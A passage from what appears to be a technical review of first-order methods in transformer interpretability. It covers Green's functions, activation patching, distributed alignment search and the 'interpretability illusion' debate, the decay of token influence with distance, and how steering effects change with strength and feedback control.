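Here n is the number of training examples, β controls how strongly the distribution is weighted towards low losses, and ΔL is the loss on the second dataset minus the loss on the original. To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues set φ to the increase in loss when only that head's weights vary.

Researchers can use the covariance instead of retraining the model on the new mixture. They sample many sets of weights near the trained ones and record whether φ and ΔL tend to rise and fall together. An activation Green's function, by contrast, keeps the weights fixed and describes how an edit spreads during one run on one prompt.

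Baker and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The pattern of susceptibilities separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, from other heads. But each head's susceptibilities for individual tokens correlated very little with the change in loss after ablation, so a susceptibility can't replace a first-order prediction of an activation edit's effect.

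## What do measurements of propagation add to the prediction?

Measurements of propagation could be useful, for example, for predicting changes inside the network or finding the layer where a prediction goes wrong. But a Green's function can't make the first-order prediction of M more accurate, because the sensitivity already includes every route by which an edit can affect M.

### Following an edit through GPT-2

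Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez added the same vector to the residual stream at one token at a time, and measured the length of the resulting change at every later layer and token. They did this for a list of facts about capital cities and for a repetitive version of the list. They then averaged these lengths over the edited tokens, separately for each distance in layers and tokens from the edit.

On both prompts, the response was strongest at the edited token and spread to later tokens in deeper layers. On the repetitive prompt, it also rose and fell with the period of the repeated text. Attention heads that connect each token to its counterparts in earlier repeats could cause this, but the experiment doesn't identify the heads involved.

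These are measured responses to a finite edit, so they include nonlinear effects. They also describe only one direction, and a different vector at the same token could spread differently. The averages for distant tokens come from fewer edits, because only the early tokens have many tokens after them.

In a separate experiment, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez mapped the length of the sensitivity vector at each layer and token. This length is the largest first-order effect that an edit of length 1 could have there. A limited set of sites accounted for most of the total.

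The architecture guarantees some of this concentration. M depends on the logits at the final token, so after the last block the sensitivity is exactly zero at every other token. Because of normalisation, an edit of length 1 also has a larger effect where the residual stream vector is short, so a long sensitivity vector doesn't prove that the model's behaviour depends on that site. The map doesn't require a Green's function.

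### Re-injecting the response at a middle layer

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also tested whether a response can be handed over at a middle layer:

1. Make an edit at an early layer and record the changes at all later layers and tokens.
2. Take the change at a middle layer.
3. Go back to the base run, add this change at the middle layer, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the later changes with those from step 1.

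If step 2 uses the full measured change, the test can't fail, because step 3 then recreates the middle-layer state from step 1 and everything after that layer depends only on this state. So the two runs must agree, apart from rounding, however large the edit is and however nonlinear the network is. The test is informative only if step 2 uses the first-order response, which is the edit multiplied by the Green's function from the early layer to the middle one.

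The paper is unclear about which version was used. Its algorithm takes the change from the edited run, but a note in the same step defines the change as the first-order response "for the linear reconstruction". The results suggest the first-order version was used, because the error was smallest for medium-sized edits and grew for large ones, and re-injecting the full change at every token couldn't produce that growth. Some doubt remains because the paper doesn't explain how the first-order response was obtained.

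Even the first-order version tests less than it may seem to, because it measures only nonlinearity before the middle layer. Both runs use the real network after that layer. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez motivate the test by saying that the Green's function across many layers is approximately the product of the Green's functions across fewer layers, but for exact derivatives, the chain rule makes this exactly true in any smooth network.

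For example, suppose a two-layer network acts on a single number. One layer squares the number and the other triples it. The input is 1, and the edit adds 0.5.

| Change in the output | Square, then triple | Triple, then square |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Full response re-injected after the first layer | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| First-order response re-injected after the first layer | 3.00 | 11.25 |
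| First-order prediction | 3.00 | 9.00 |

Re-injecting the full response gives the right answer in both networks, although neither is linear. Re-injecting the first-order response reveals the nonlinearity only when the squaring comes first.

Because of this limitation, we can find where a prediction fails by repeating the test with the hand-over at each layer in turn. At the edited layer, the first-order response is the edit itself, so the final effect is exact. Moving the hand-over one layer later replaces one more layer with its linear approximation, and the resulting change in M is the error that this layer adds. These changes and the error from linearising the readout add up exactly to the error of the first-order prediction. In the table, the first layer of one network adds its whole error of 0.75, and the second layer of the other adds its whole error of 2.25.

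In a 12-layer model, the test takes only one forward product and about a dozen partial runs per edit. The sensitivity alone doesn't give this breakdown, because it contains only the final total. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez report the error for one hand-over layer, so they haven't used the test in this way.

### What the slices look like

The experiments also include some site-to-site slices of the Green's function. For the same token in adjacent layers, the largest entries lie on the diagonal, so each coordinate of the stream mostly affects the same coordinate in the next layer.

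We should expect a strong diagonal because the residual connection makes the layer's Jacobian I + D. The identity has only 768 nonzero entries, all on the diagonal, while D can have up to 589,824. If D had the same overall size as the identity and were spread evenly, a typical entry of D would be about 28 times smaller than a diagonal entry of the identity. The diagonal can therefore be strong even when the layer adds as much change as it passes on. Plotting D alone would show more of what the layer does.

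Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez write that the structure of the Green's function "survives strong reduction". However, in slices from layer 0 to layer 11, they found that the energy (the sum of the squared entries) was spread over many entries. They conclude that keeping only the largest entries would not compress a slice well.

We can study a few chosen slices without calculating the others, but the chosen slices don't summarise the ones we leave out. Within each slice, no small set of entries can replace the rest.

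A slice could still be compressible in another way. If every entry of a matrix is the same, its energy is spread as evenly as possible, yet the matrix responds to only one input direction and produces changes in only one output direction. This structure can be seen in the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few are large and the rest are small, a few directions account for most of the response.

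Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, calculated singular values for slices in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. Each slice runs from the middle block to the last block and from one token to the next. They calculated 768 slices per model, using 96 texts, including computer code, recipes and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The streams in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 numbers, so calculating all 768 slices for that model takes about 2.4 million backward products.

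Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the singular values, which suggests a gradual decline with no clear cutoff. Compressing a slice therefore requires choosing how much error to accept. They didn't test how well a compressed slice predicts the effects of edits.

### Reusing a slice on other prompts

When Ostrow and colleagues averaged their 768 slices, the average resembled the individual slices in neither its singular values nor its main directions. Using one average slice for many prompts would save a lot of computation, but this result suggests it would not work well.

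For example, suppose that on one prompt a slice passes on the first of two numbers and blocks the second, and on another prompt it does the reverse. The average over the two passes on half of each number, which is wrong for both prompts.

For a given edit direction, the length of the average response is the product of three factors:

- the average length of the individual responses
- how well the responses agree across token distances
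- how well they agree across contexts

The second and third factors lie between 0 and 1. If an edit has a large effect on every prompt but the direction of the effect reverses on half of them, the third factor is zero and so is the average effect. The Jacobian lens uses such an average, so it gives more weight to directions with consistent effects. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the product of the factors predicts which directions stand out in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences.

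### How influence falls with distance

*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) describes gradient measurements in Pythia models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The measurements show how much a small change to an earlier token's embedding affects the model's next-token prediction, on text from Gutenberg and WikiText-103. If r is the distance in tokens, the median influence relative to its value at distance zero is approximately

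G(r) ≈ γ + β(r + 1)^(−p)

with p between about 0.7 and 0.9. The constant γ is a floor that the influence approaches at long distances. This formula fitted much better than exponential decay.

If we ignore the floor, p = 0.8 means that influence falls by about 43% each time r + 1 doubles. Ten tokens away, it is still about 15% of its initial value, whereas an exponential with the same fall over the first token would be down to 0.4%. The slow decline also makes distant tokens important as a group. In a 1,000-token context, the 900 most distant tokens would have about 47% of the total influence, although each has very little.

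The power law persisted when the tokens were in random order, even though the model's predictions became poor, so the decline doesn't depend on coherent sentences. Models with random weights didn't have the power law, which suggests that it develops during training. This is compatible with Chowdhury's U-shaped profile in untrained models, which is also uneven but doesn't follow a power law.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, also found a power law using the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token, but with lower exponents of about one half to two thirds. One possible reason is that the other formula includes a floor. If influence levels off, a power law without a floor must decline more slowly to fit the same data.

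Influence declined more slowly with distance in larger models, and between a fifth and a third of it came from more than 512 tokens back. The most recent token still accounted for a median share of between 22% and 48% of the influence on the logits at its position, depending on the model.

These profiles describe typical tokens, so we can't use them to conclude that a particular distant token is safe to ignore. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) reports results for a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. The average influence of tokens beyond a given distance fell quickly as that distance grew, but the largest influence didn't. A language model answering a question about a name from several pages earlier may likewise depend heavily on one distant token.

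The decay law also doesn't help predict the effect of a particular edit, since a backward pass gives the sensitivity at every token for that specific prompt. It could be more useful in designing models. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* compares the slow decline to the weak long-range interactions in some differential equations, which numerical methods often handle on a coarser grid. The paper proposes that language models could use a similar coarse mechanism for distant tokens.

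### Intermediate effects, many outputs and separate paths

Green's functions also predict changes to activations in the middle of the network, but we don't yet know how accurate these predictions are. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez measured responses to edits and calculated slices, but they didn't use the slices to predict the responses. Their good results for M don't show that the intermediate predictions are accurate, because errors at intermediate sites could cancel before they reach the output, or lie in directions that don't affect M.

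Maiorca and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They moved one token's embedding slightly in a random direction and recalculated the derivatives of the logits. The derivatives changed by roughly the same percentage as the embedding, and tended to change less in larger models. If this proportion held for a 20% edit, the slope would change by about 20% by the end of the edit and by about 10% on average, so the first-order error would be around 10%.

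This is encouraging for small edits, but patches are often much larger. Replacing one word's embedding with another's can produce a displacement as long as the embedding itself. The response may also be more linear along random directions than along the directions researchers want to edit.

Using the same derivatives for many outputs is a simpler advantage. *Jacobian Scopes* takes the derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the input tokens, and uses it to study three kinds of output: particular logits, the whole predicted distribution and the model's confidence. (*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) calls these variants Semantic, Fisher and Temperature Scopes.)

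In GPT-2 small, the 768 backward products for the final token's stream are also enough to compute the first-order sensitivities of all of that token's roughly 50,000 logits, because every logit depends on the same 768 numbers. But for two or three outputs, a separate backward pass for each takes far less computation.

Splitting an effect by path can help explain it, for example by showing that some contributions cancel. Maiorca and colleagues measured how the contributions of attention heads combine within a layer, with attention weights held constant. In four trained models, the size of the combined contribution was only 22% to 39% of the sum of the individual sizes.

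Most of the difference arises because the heads write in nearly perpendicular directions. Exactly perpendicular contributions would give 26% to 42%, so cancellation plays a smaller part. Adding up the sizes of the heads' contributions would overstate their combined size by a factor of about 2.6 to 4.6.

Maiorca and colleagues also argue that a path through two heads should carry less influence than the heads' separate strengths suggest. If the heads' matrices had random orientations, the path's strength would be roughly √(head width / stream width) times its largest possible value. In GPT-2 small, that factor is √(64/768), or about 0.29. But they acknowledge that trained heads that work together don't have random orientations, and these are the heads researchers look for in circuits.

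All of these uses require a fixed text. When a model generates text, a small edit may eventually make it produce a different token, which changes the input to every later step. The most likely token stays the same until two logits cross and then changes abruptly, so derivatives can't describe the effect of that change.

*Chaos in reason* tracks this kind of divergence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The edits were small enough to keep the text on topic but large enough to make it diverge measurably. Both the hidden states and the meanings of the generated sentences showed signs of sensitivity to the starting point. A Green's function can help explain how the first token changes, but derivatives have to be computed separately for the new text.

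### Carrying response maps over to larger models

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez propose using a small model's responses to choose patch sites in a larger one. The proposal is untested and assumes that models from the same family approximate a shared pattern of responses.

Each site would have a fingerprint consisting of what affects it and what it affects, which are a row and a column of the Green's function. The method would then look for a matrix Ψ that matches sites in the small model to sites in the large one. If G is the small model's Green's function and G′ the large model's, a good match should satisfy

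G′Ψ ≈ ΨG

Following an edit through the small model and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the edit first and then following it through the large model. To avoid calculating all of G′, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez suggest matching the equations for individual steps in depth, using a limited number of Jacobian products. They would then check the best candidates by patching them in the large model.

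The equation doesn't determine the match by itself. Setting Ψ to zero satisfies it perfectly but matches nothing. If the two models were identical, Ψ could be either the identity or G. The match therefore depends heavily on extra constraints. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez recognise that the small model's responses aren't enough, and suggest constraining the match with the large model's weights or activations, or with a few calibration patches.

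The closest thing to a test in their paper is a comparison of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on the country prompts. The effect of patching the final token rises in the late layers of both models, so the curves look similar when plotted against relative depth. This broad similarity doesn't show that specific sites or directions correspond.

Maiorca and colleagues offer stronger evidence that models share some response patterns. For each of 16 models, they mapped how strongly each input token influenced the predictions for a document. After they removed the average effect of position, each model's map had a mean rank correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the other models. The correlation was 0.68 when they left the model's own family out of the consensus, and about 0.03 when they compared maps from different documents.

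They also prove that two models with similar next-token predictions must have similar derivatives from input to output, if both models are smooth enough and meet some other conditions. In their measurements, pairs with more similar predictions did have more similar influence maps. But they didn't show that real models meet the theorem's conditions everywhere, nor did they test its numerical bound.

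Networks with very different internal operations can depend on their input tokens in similar ways, so similar derivatives from input to output don't imply similar routes through the layers. Four Mamba models, which have no attention layers, had influence maps that correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention pattern of the transformers, compared with 0.50 for the transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B.

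The evidence about internal similarity is mixed. Maiorca and colleagues compared how much the attention heads at different relative depths contributed, and found a mean correlation of 0.78 between models of the same family but only 0.37 between models with different architectures. The proposal concerns models of the same family, so the higher figure applies and gives some reason to expect layers to match roughly, although the comparison didn't match individual heads or residual-stream directions.

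A test of the proposal would need to compare it with attribution patching, which quickly ranks sites using the large model's own sensitivities. The transferred map would have to find important sites that this ranking misses, or save enough computation elsewhere to justify measuring the small model and matching it to the large one.

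## What does first-order theory say about which direction to edit?

So far we have predicted the effect of a given edit. People who steer a model often need to do the reverse and find an edit that changes M by a certain amount. To first order, finding one takes a single line of algebra, but it's harder to tell whether that edit resembles anything the network does by itself.

### The shortest edit

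Let g be the sensitivity of M at some site. The predicted effect of an edit δ is g·δ, which equals ‖g‖‖δ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For a fixed length, this is largest when θ is zero, so the best direction is the sensitivity itself. The shortest edit that changes M by c is therefore

δ = c g/‖g‖²

In the earlier example with two tokens and two layers, the sensitivities were 1.82 and 2.2. The shortest edit that raises M by 1 is (0.22, 0.27), with length 0.35. Editing only the second token would take a change of 0.45.

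The shortest edit depends on how we measure length. If we add up the sizes of the changes instead of their squares, the shortest edit changes only the second token. Or suppose the first token's activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The edit of 0.22 to the first token's activation is then more than two standard deviations. If we measure each change in standard deviations and add up the squares, the shortest edit is about (0.004, 0.45), which leaves the first token almost unchanged.

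In a real network, too, the sensitivity g includes every direction that would affect M, even those in which the activation hardly varies on real text. A short edit along g can therefore produce a state that does not normally occur in the network, and training has done little to make later layers respond sensibly to it.

Differences between prompts are usually less efficient but more natural. A displacement at an angle θ to the sensitivity has to be 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest edit to have the same predicted effect, which is nearly six times as long at 80°. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez found that the France-minus-Spain displacement and others like it lay at less than 90° to the sensitivity and were aligned with the differences between the countries' embeddings and between the capitals' embeddings. In GPT-2 medium, adding the displacement usually gave the new capital nearly the same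 rank in the vocabulary as it had on its own prompt.

The shortest edit can also lie far outside the linear regime. In the earlier example of the saturated attention head, M(a) = 4σ(a) and a = −4. The slope there is 0.07, so the formula gives an edit of 14.2 to raise M by 1. That edit raises M by 3.93, and an edit of 3 would have been enough.

### When part of a patch beats the whole

If a researcher patches only along a direction d of length 1, the edit is (d·δ)d, where δ is the full displacement. Doing this for a complete set of perpendicular directions splits δ into parts that add up to δ. First-order predictions are linear, so the predicted effects of the parts add up to the predicted effect of the full edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz build on this fact in *Whose Effect Is It?*. One part can have a larger predicted effect than the full edit, but only if the other parts together move M in the opposite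 direction.

Published results contain many such cases. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the source prompt's answer. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. One possible interpretation is that DAS isolates the relevant concept and leaves out irrelevant information.

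To find out how large the effect of one direction can be, Tanyel and Ayvaz write it as (g·d)(d·δ). Its average over prompt pairs is dᵀSd, where

S = average of ½(gδᵀ + δgᵀ)

The diagonal entries of S add up to the effect of the whole patch. The effect of a single direction can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. For one prompt pair, these two eigenvalues are ½(g·δ − ‖g‖‖δ‖) and ½(g·δ + ‖g‖‖δ‖), where g is the gradient at the midpoint of the edit. The larger one exceeds the effect of the whole patch, g·δ, unless g and δ point the same way.

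In their two-dimensional example, δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The best direction lies halfway between them:

| Patch | Change in the activation | Effect on M |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction only | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The second number is the same in both runs, so it can't tell us how the prompts differ. Patching along the best direction still changes it, because that direction points partly along it, and this changes M. The remainder then reverses the change to the second number. Patching along δ alone or along g alone would give exactly 1.

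If all prompt pairs share the same gradient direction, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that gradient and the average displacement. This factor is 1.207 at 45° and about 3.4 at 80°.

### The training objective sets the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last block's output at the final token. Patching this whole vector reproduces the source run's logits exactly, so the size of the full effect is known.

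They first trained DAS with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. This loss keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so minimizing it can push the direction's effect past the whole effect. The trained direction exceeded the whole effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole effect. In a task where Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a short film review and has to conclude that the film is "great" or "terrible", the trained direction moved M 2.98 times as far as the whole vector did.

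They then changed only the loss, training DAS from the same initial directions to match the whole effect by minimising a squared error. The median result was now 3.0% away from the whole effect. This is partly expected, since training towards a target tends to reach it if some direction can. But it means that the size of a trained direction's effect depends heavily on the loss the researcher chose, so a large effect alone is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

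In some of the tasks, the whole patch also copies unrelated differences, which could partly offset its effect on M and make it a poor standard. These tasks test subject-verb agreement, but their prompts change the noun as well as its number, as with "senators" and "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess remained about the same.

On tasks with two fixed answers, the angle θ predicted the largest possible effect before any training, with a median error between 2.1% and 5.6% depending on the model. The median angle was 79.7°. The linear theory did less well in Gemma-2-9B, where some directions had larger effects than the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks. No direction exceeded the maximum once the model's cap on its logits was removed.

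Inside the network, they trained DAS directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and word in six small models. At about 90% of these, patching along the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. At the word "cherished" in the film review, for example, patching the whole vector in layer 10 produced about 10% of the total effect, while DAS produced 86%. When they held the attention weights fixed, 89% of the DAS effect disappeared.

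First-order theory may explain why patching a single direction can have an effect when patching the whole activation does not. Let s be the gradient of a head's attention score and δ the change in the activation under a whole patch. The whole patch changes the score by about s·δ, while patching a single direction can raise it by up to about ½(s·δ + ‖s‖‖δ‖). If s and δ are perpendicular, the whole patch has no first-order effect on the score, but the single direction may raise it enough to change a saturated head's attention. However, a predictor based on this idea was no better than simpler ones at finding where DAS works through attention. The first-order maximum was also not a reliable limit inside the network, where at least one of three trained directions exceeded it at 4,894 of the 18,221 sites.

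### Do trained directions create the pathways they find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had raised a closely related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They describe a direction made of two perpendicular parts:

- a disconnected part, which differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output
- a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts

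Suppose that δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). The first number is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect M. The second is dormant, meaning that it affects M but is the same for both prompts. Patching the whole activation changes only the first number, so M stays the same. Patching along the direction halfway between δ and g adds ½ to each number, so M rises by ½. This patch uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which then affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to reveal a variable that the network uses when it has really created one.

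They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. On the name-completion task, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task, yet patching along the direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

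The same mechanism could explain why researchers can sometimes change a model's answer to a factual question by slightly changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such a weight change is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it may work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label, partly because they dispute the test for an illusion. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction, which doesn't affect the output, and checks whether the direction's effect survives. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which copies an input x into hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides consider (0, 0, 1) the correct direction because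 the third unit carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves only 20% of the effect, so it fails the test.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model output the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, a direction in the residual stream succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP. The logit difference can hide this failure. If the probability of a name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the same name is still more likely. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may only force one answer.

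These objections weaken the test and the examples more than the mechanism, which follows from simple algebra. The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network is able to do, whereas Makelov and colleagues focus on what the network does on the prompts in question.

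Comparing a direction with the whole activation helps with the second question but doesn't settle it. The whole activation can have almost no effect either because a pathway is dormant or because two active pathways cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that pathways could cancel, but consider it unlikely that so many MLP layers contain pairs that cancel so closely. The comparison can also miss an illusion. In the toy network, the direction they call illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Conversely, the direction they consider faithful in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than the whole vector, lowering the logit difference by 140.7% rather than 123.6%.

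### How the effect of steering changes with strength

Steering adds αv to an activation, and to first order, M changes in proportion to α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out what this implies for probabilities in a simplified model where the logits are an exactly linear function of the activation. Its steering vector is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it.

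In this model, each token has a score r, which is its average log-probability after texts with the concept minus its average after texts without it. Steering adds αr to the token's logit. The token's probability therefore rises as long as r is above the average score of the model's predictions, and falls once the average has overtaken it. Suppose that someone steers towards joy and only three tokens are possible, with scores of 0, 1 and 2:

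| Strength α | "fine" (r = 0) | "happy" (r = 1) | "ecstatic" (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The logit difference between "happy" and "fine" rises by exactly α at every edit strength α, so the first-order prediction is exact. For the probability of "happy" at α = 6, the first-order prediction is a rise of 0.48, but the probability actually falls by 0.07. "Happy" gains probability at first, then loses it to a token that fits the concept better.

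If the same model has learned its training data perfectly, its average loss on that data is at a minimum, so the loss has zero slope in every steering direction and increases in proportion to α² for small α. Doubling a weak steering vector doubles its effect on the logits but roughly quadruples its side effect on the loss. A first-order prediction of that side effect is always zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared these results with measurements in eleven language models and found the same shapes. When they steered a middle layer towards concepts such as "evil", the probabilities of most related tokens rose and then fell as the strength increased, while a few kept rising. The share of sampled texts that another model judged to express the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. On ordinary web text, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0. It levelled off at large strengths in either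 direction because normalisation leaves little except the steering vector.

In some cases, however, strong steering made punctuation the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before it expressed the concept. The tokens that dominated at high strength matched those with the most extreme scores only when the researchers steered the final layer. After an edit to a middle layer, the remaining blocks change the result in ways that a linear readout doesn't capture.

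*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a linear readout to decide which layer to steer. It passes the steering vector through the final normalisation and the output matrix, skipping the layers in between. Across 24 groups of concepts, steering had stronger effects where the model's readout could already pick out the concept from the activation. For factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 15, where the readout score was zero even though the information was present in a nonlinear form.

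This shortcut is cruder than a sensitivity because it leaves out the effects of later layers. It can't explain why steering at middle layers worked for the character traits that Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied. Those experiments also steered every token of the prompt, so later attention layers could draw on more edited positions.

The value of α means little by itself. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports testing strengths of up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, because the Qwen model's activations are smaller. Excessive steering pushed the rate of sycophantic answers towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Someone who looked only at this rate could mistake a broken model for a less sycophantic one.

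The right strength may also vary from prompt to prompt, since the peak for each token in the simplified model depends on the context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as one possible reason why steering fails on many individual prompts. Another is that a single fixed vector may be too simple to represent the change each prompt needs. These explanations are hypotheses, but a sensitivity could help with both problems because it is specific to a prompt.

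### Steering as a control problem

Some recent steering methods use feedback, much as a thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating instead of running it for a fixed time. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) show in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that common steering methods correspond to proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error. They add two standard terms from engineering, one that responds to the accumulated error and one that responds to how fast the error is changing. They report that this steers more reliably than existing methods across several model families.

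*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the layers as successive time steps and uses Jacobians to linearise each one around a reference run. It then solves a standard control problem, the linear-quadratic regulator, to find the edits that minimise a weighted sum of the squared error in a chosen feature and the squared size of the edits.

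Without feedback, editing at several layers would add little to the formula for the shortest edit. Suppose the first of two layers doubles a change and the second leaves it unchanged. An edit before the first layer then has a sensitivity of 2, and an edit between the layers has a sensitivity of 1. The shortest pair of edits that raises the output by 1 is (0.4, 0.2), which is again proportional to the sensitivities.

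Feedback helps when the linear approximation is wrong. If the first layer multiplies the change by only 1.5, the first edit arrives as 0.6 instead of 0.8. With the planned second edit, the output rises by only 0.8. A controller that measures the 0.6 can increase the second edit to 0.4 and reach the target. Feedback can't correct errors that arise after the last edit, and the weight on edit size may make the controller stop short of the target.

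The method relies on each layer's Jacobian being similar for all the activations that steering can produce, and the paper reports that it is. Each Jacobian has the form I + D, so some of the similarity may come from the identity matrix they all share. If D were as large as the identity but pointed in an unrelated direction for each activation, two Jacobians could still have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Comparing D alone would be a stricter test. It would also help reconcile this result with Ostrow and colleagues' finding that Jacobians across many layers differ a lot from one text to another.

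### Working back from an effect to a patch

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez state the most general version of the problem, which they call patch inference. They want the source J, an edit that may cover many layers and tokens, that

- has the lowest cost C(J)
- changes M by the desired amount
- obeys the network's own equations after it enters

The cost function can favour small edits, edits at few sites, or edits in particular layers and directions. The paper combines the forward and backward equations into general conditions that a solution must meet, but it doesn't solve the problem for any network. All its experiments go from a known edit to its effect.

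If the penalty is the squared length of the edit and the response is linear, the solution is the shortest edit described at the start of this section, with the sensitivities of all the allowed sites joined into one vector. Other penalties give different solutions, as the two-token example showed.

The target can also be a chosen change in later activations inside the network. The edit J then has to satisfy the matrix equation GJ = target, where G is the Green's function. This can be much harder to satisfy. If G shrinks changes in one direction to a hundredth of their size, producing a change of 0.1 in that direction takes an edit of 10, and the linear approximation may well fail at much smaller edits.

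Short steps can reduce this problem. In the saturated head, the formula recommended an edit of 14.2. If we instead move a by at most 1 before rerunning the model and recomputing the slope, then after three steps a has risen from −4 to −1 and M has risen by 1.004, almost exactly the target of 1. This takes three gradients instead of one, but still far fewer runs than a blind search over hundreds of dimensions.

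An edit that works doesn't necessarily show how the network produces the behaviour. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez compare patch inference to crystallography, which reconstructs a hidden structure from the pattern it produces. But a target for M gives only one equation, while an edit to one residual stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 unknowns. To first order, the edit can vary freely in 767 dimensions without changing its effect on M, so the choice of edit depends largely on the quantity being minimised. The minimising edit could easily use a dormant pathway. Restricting J to differences that occur between real prompts would rule out many such edits, although the dormant-pathway example shows that requiring the activation to vary along the chosen direction isn't enough.
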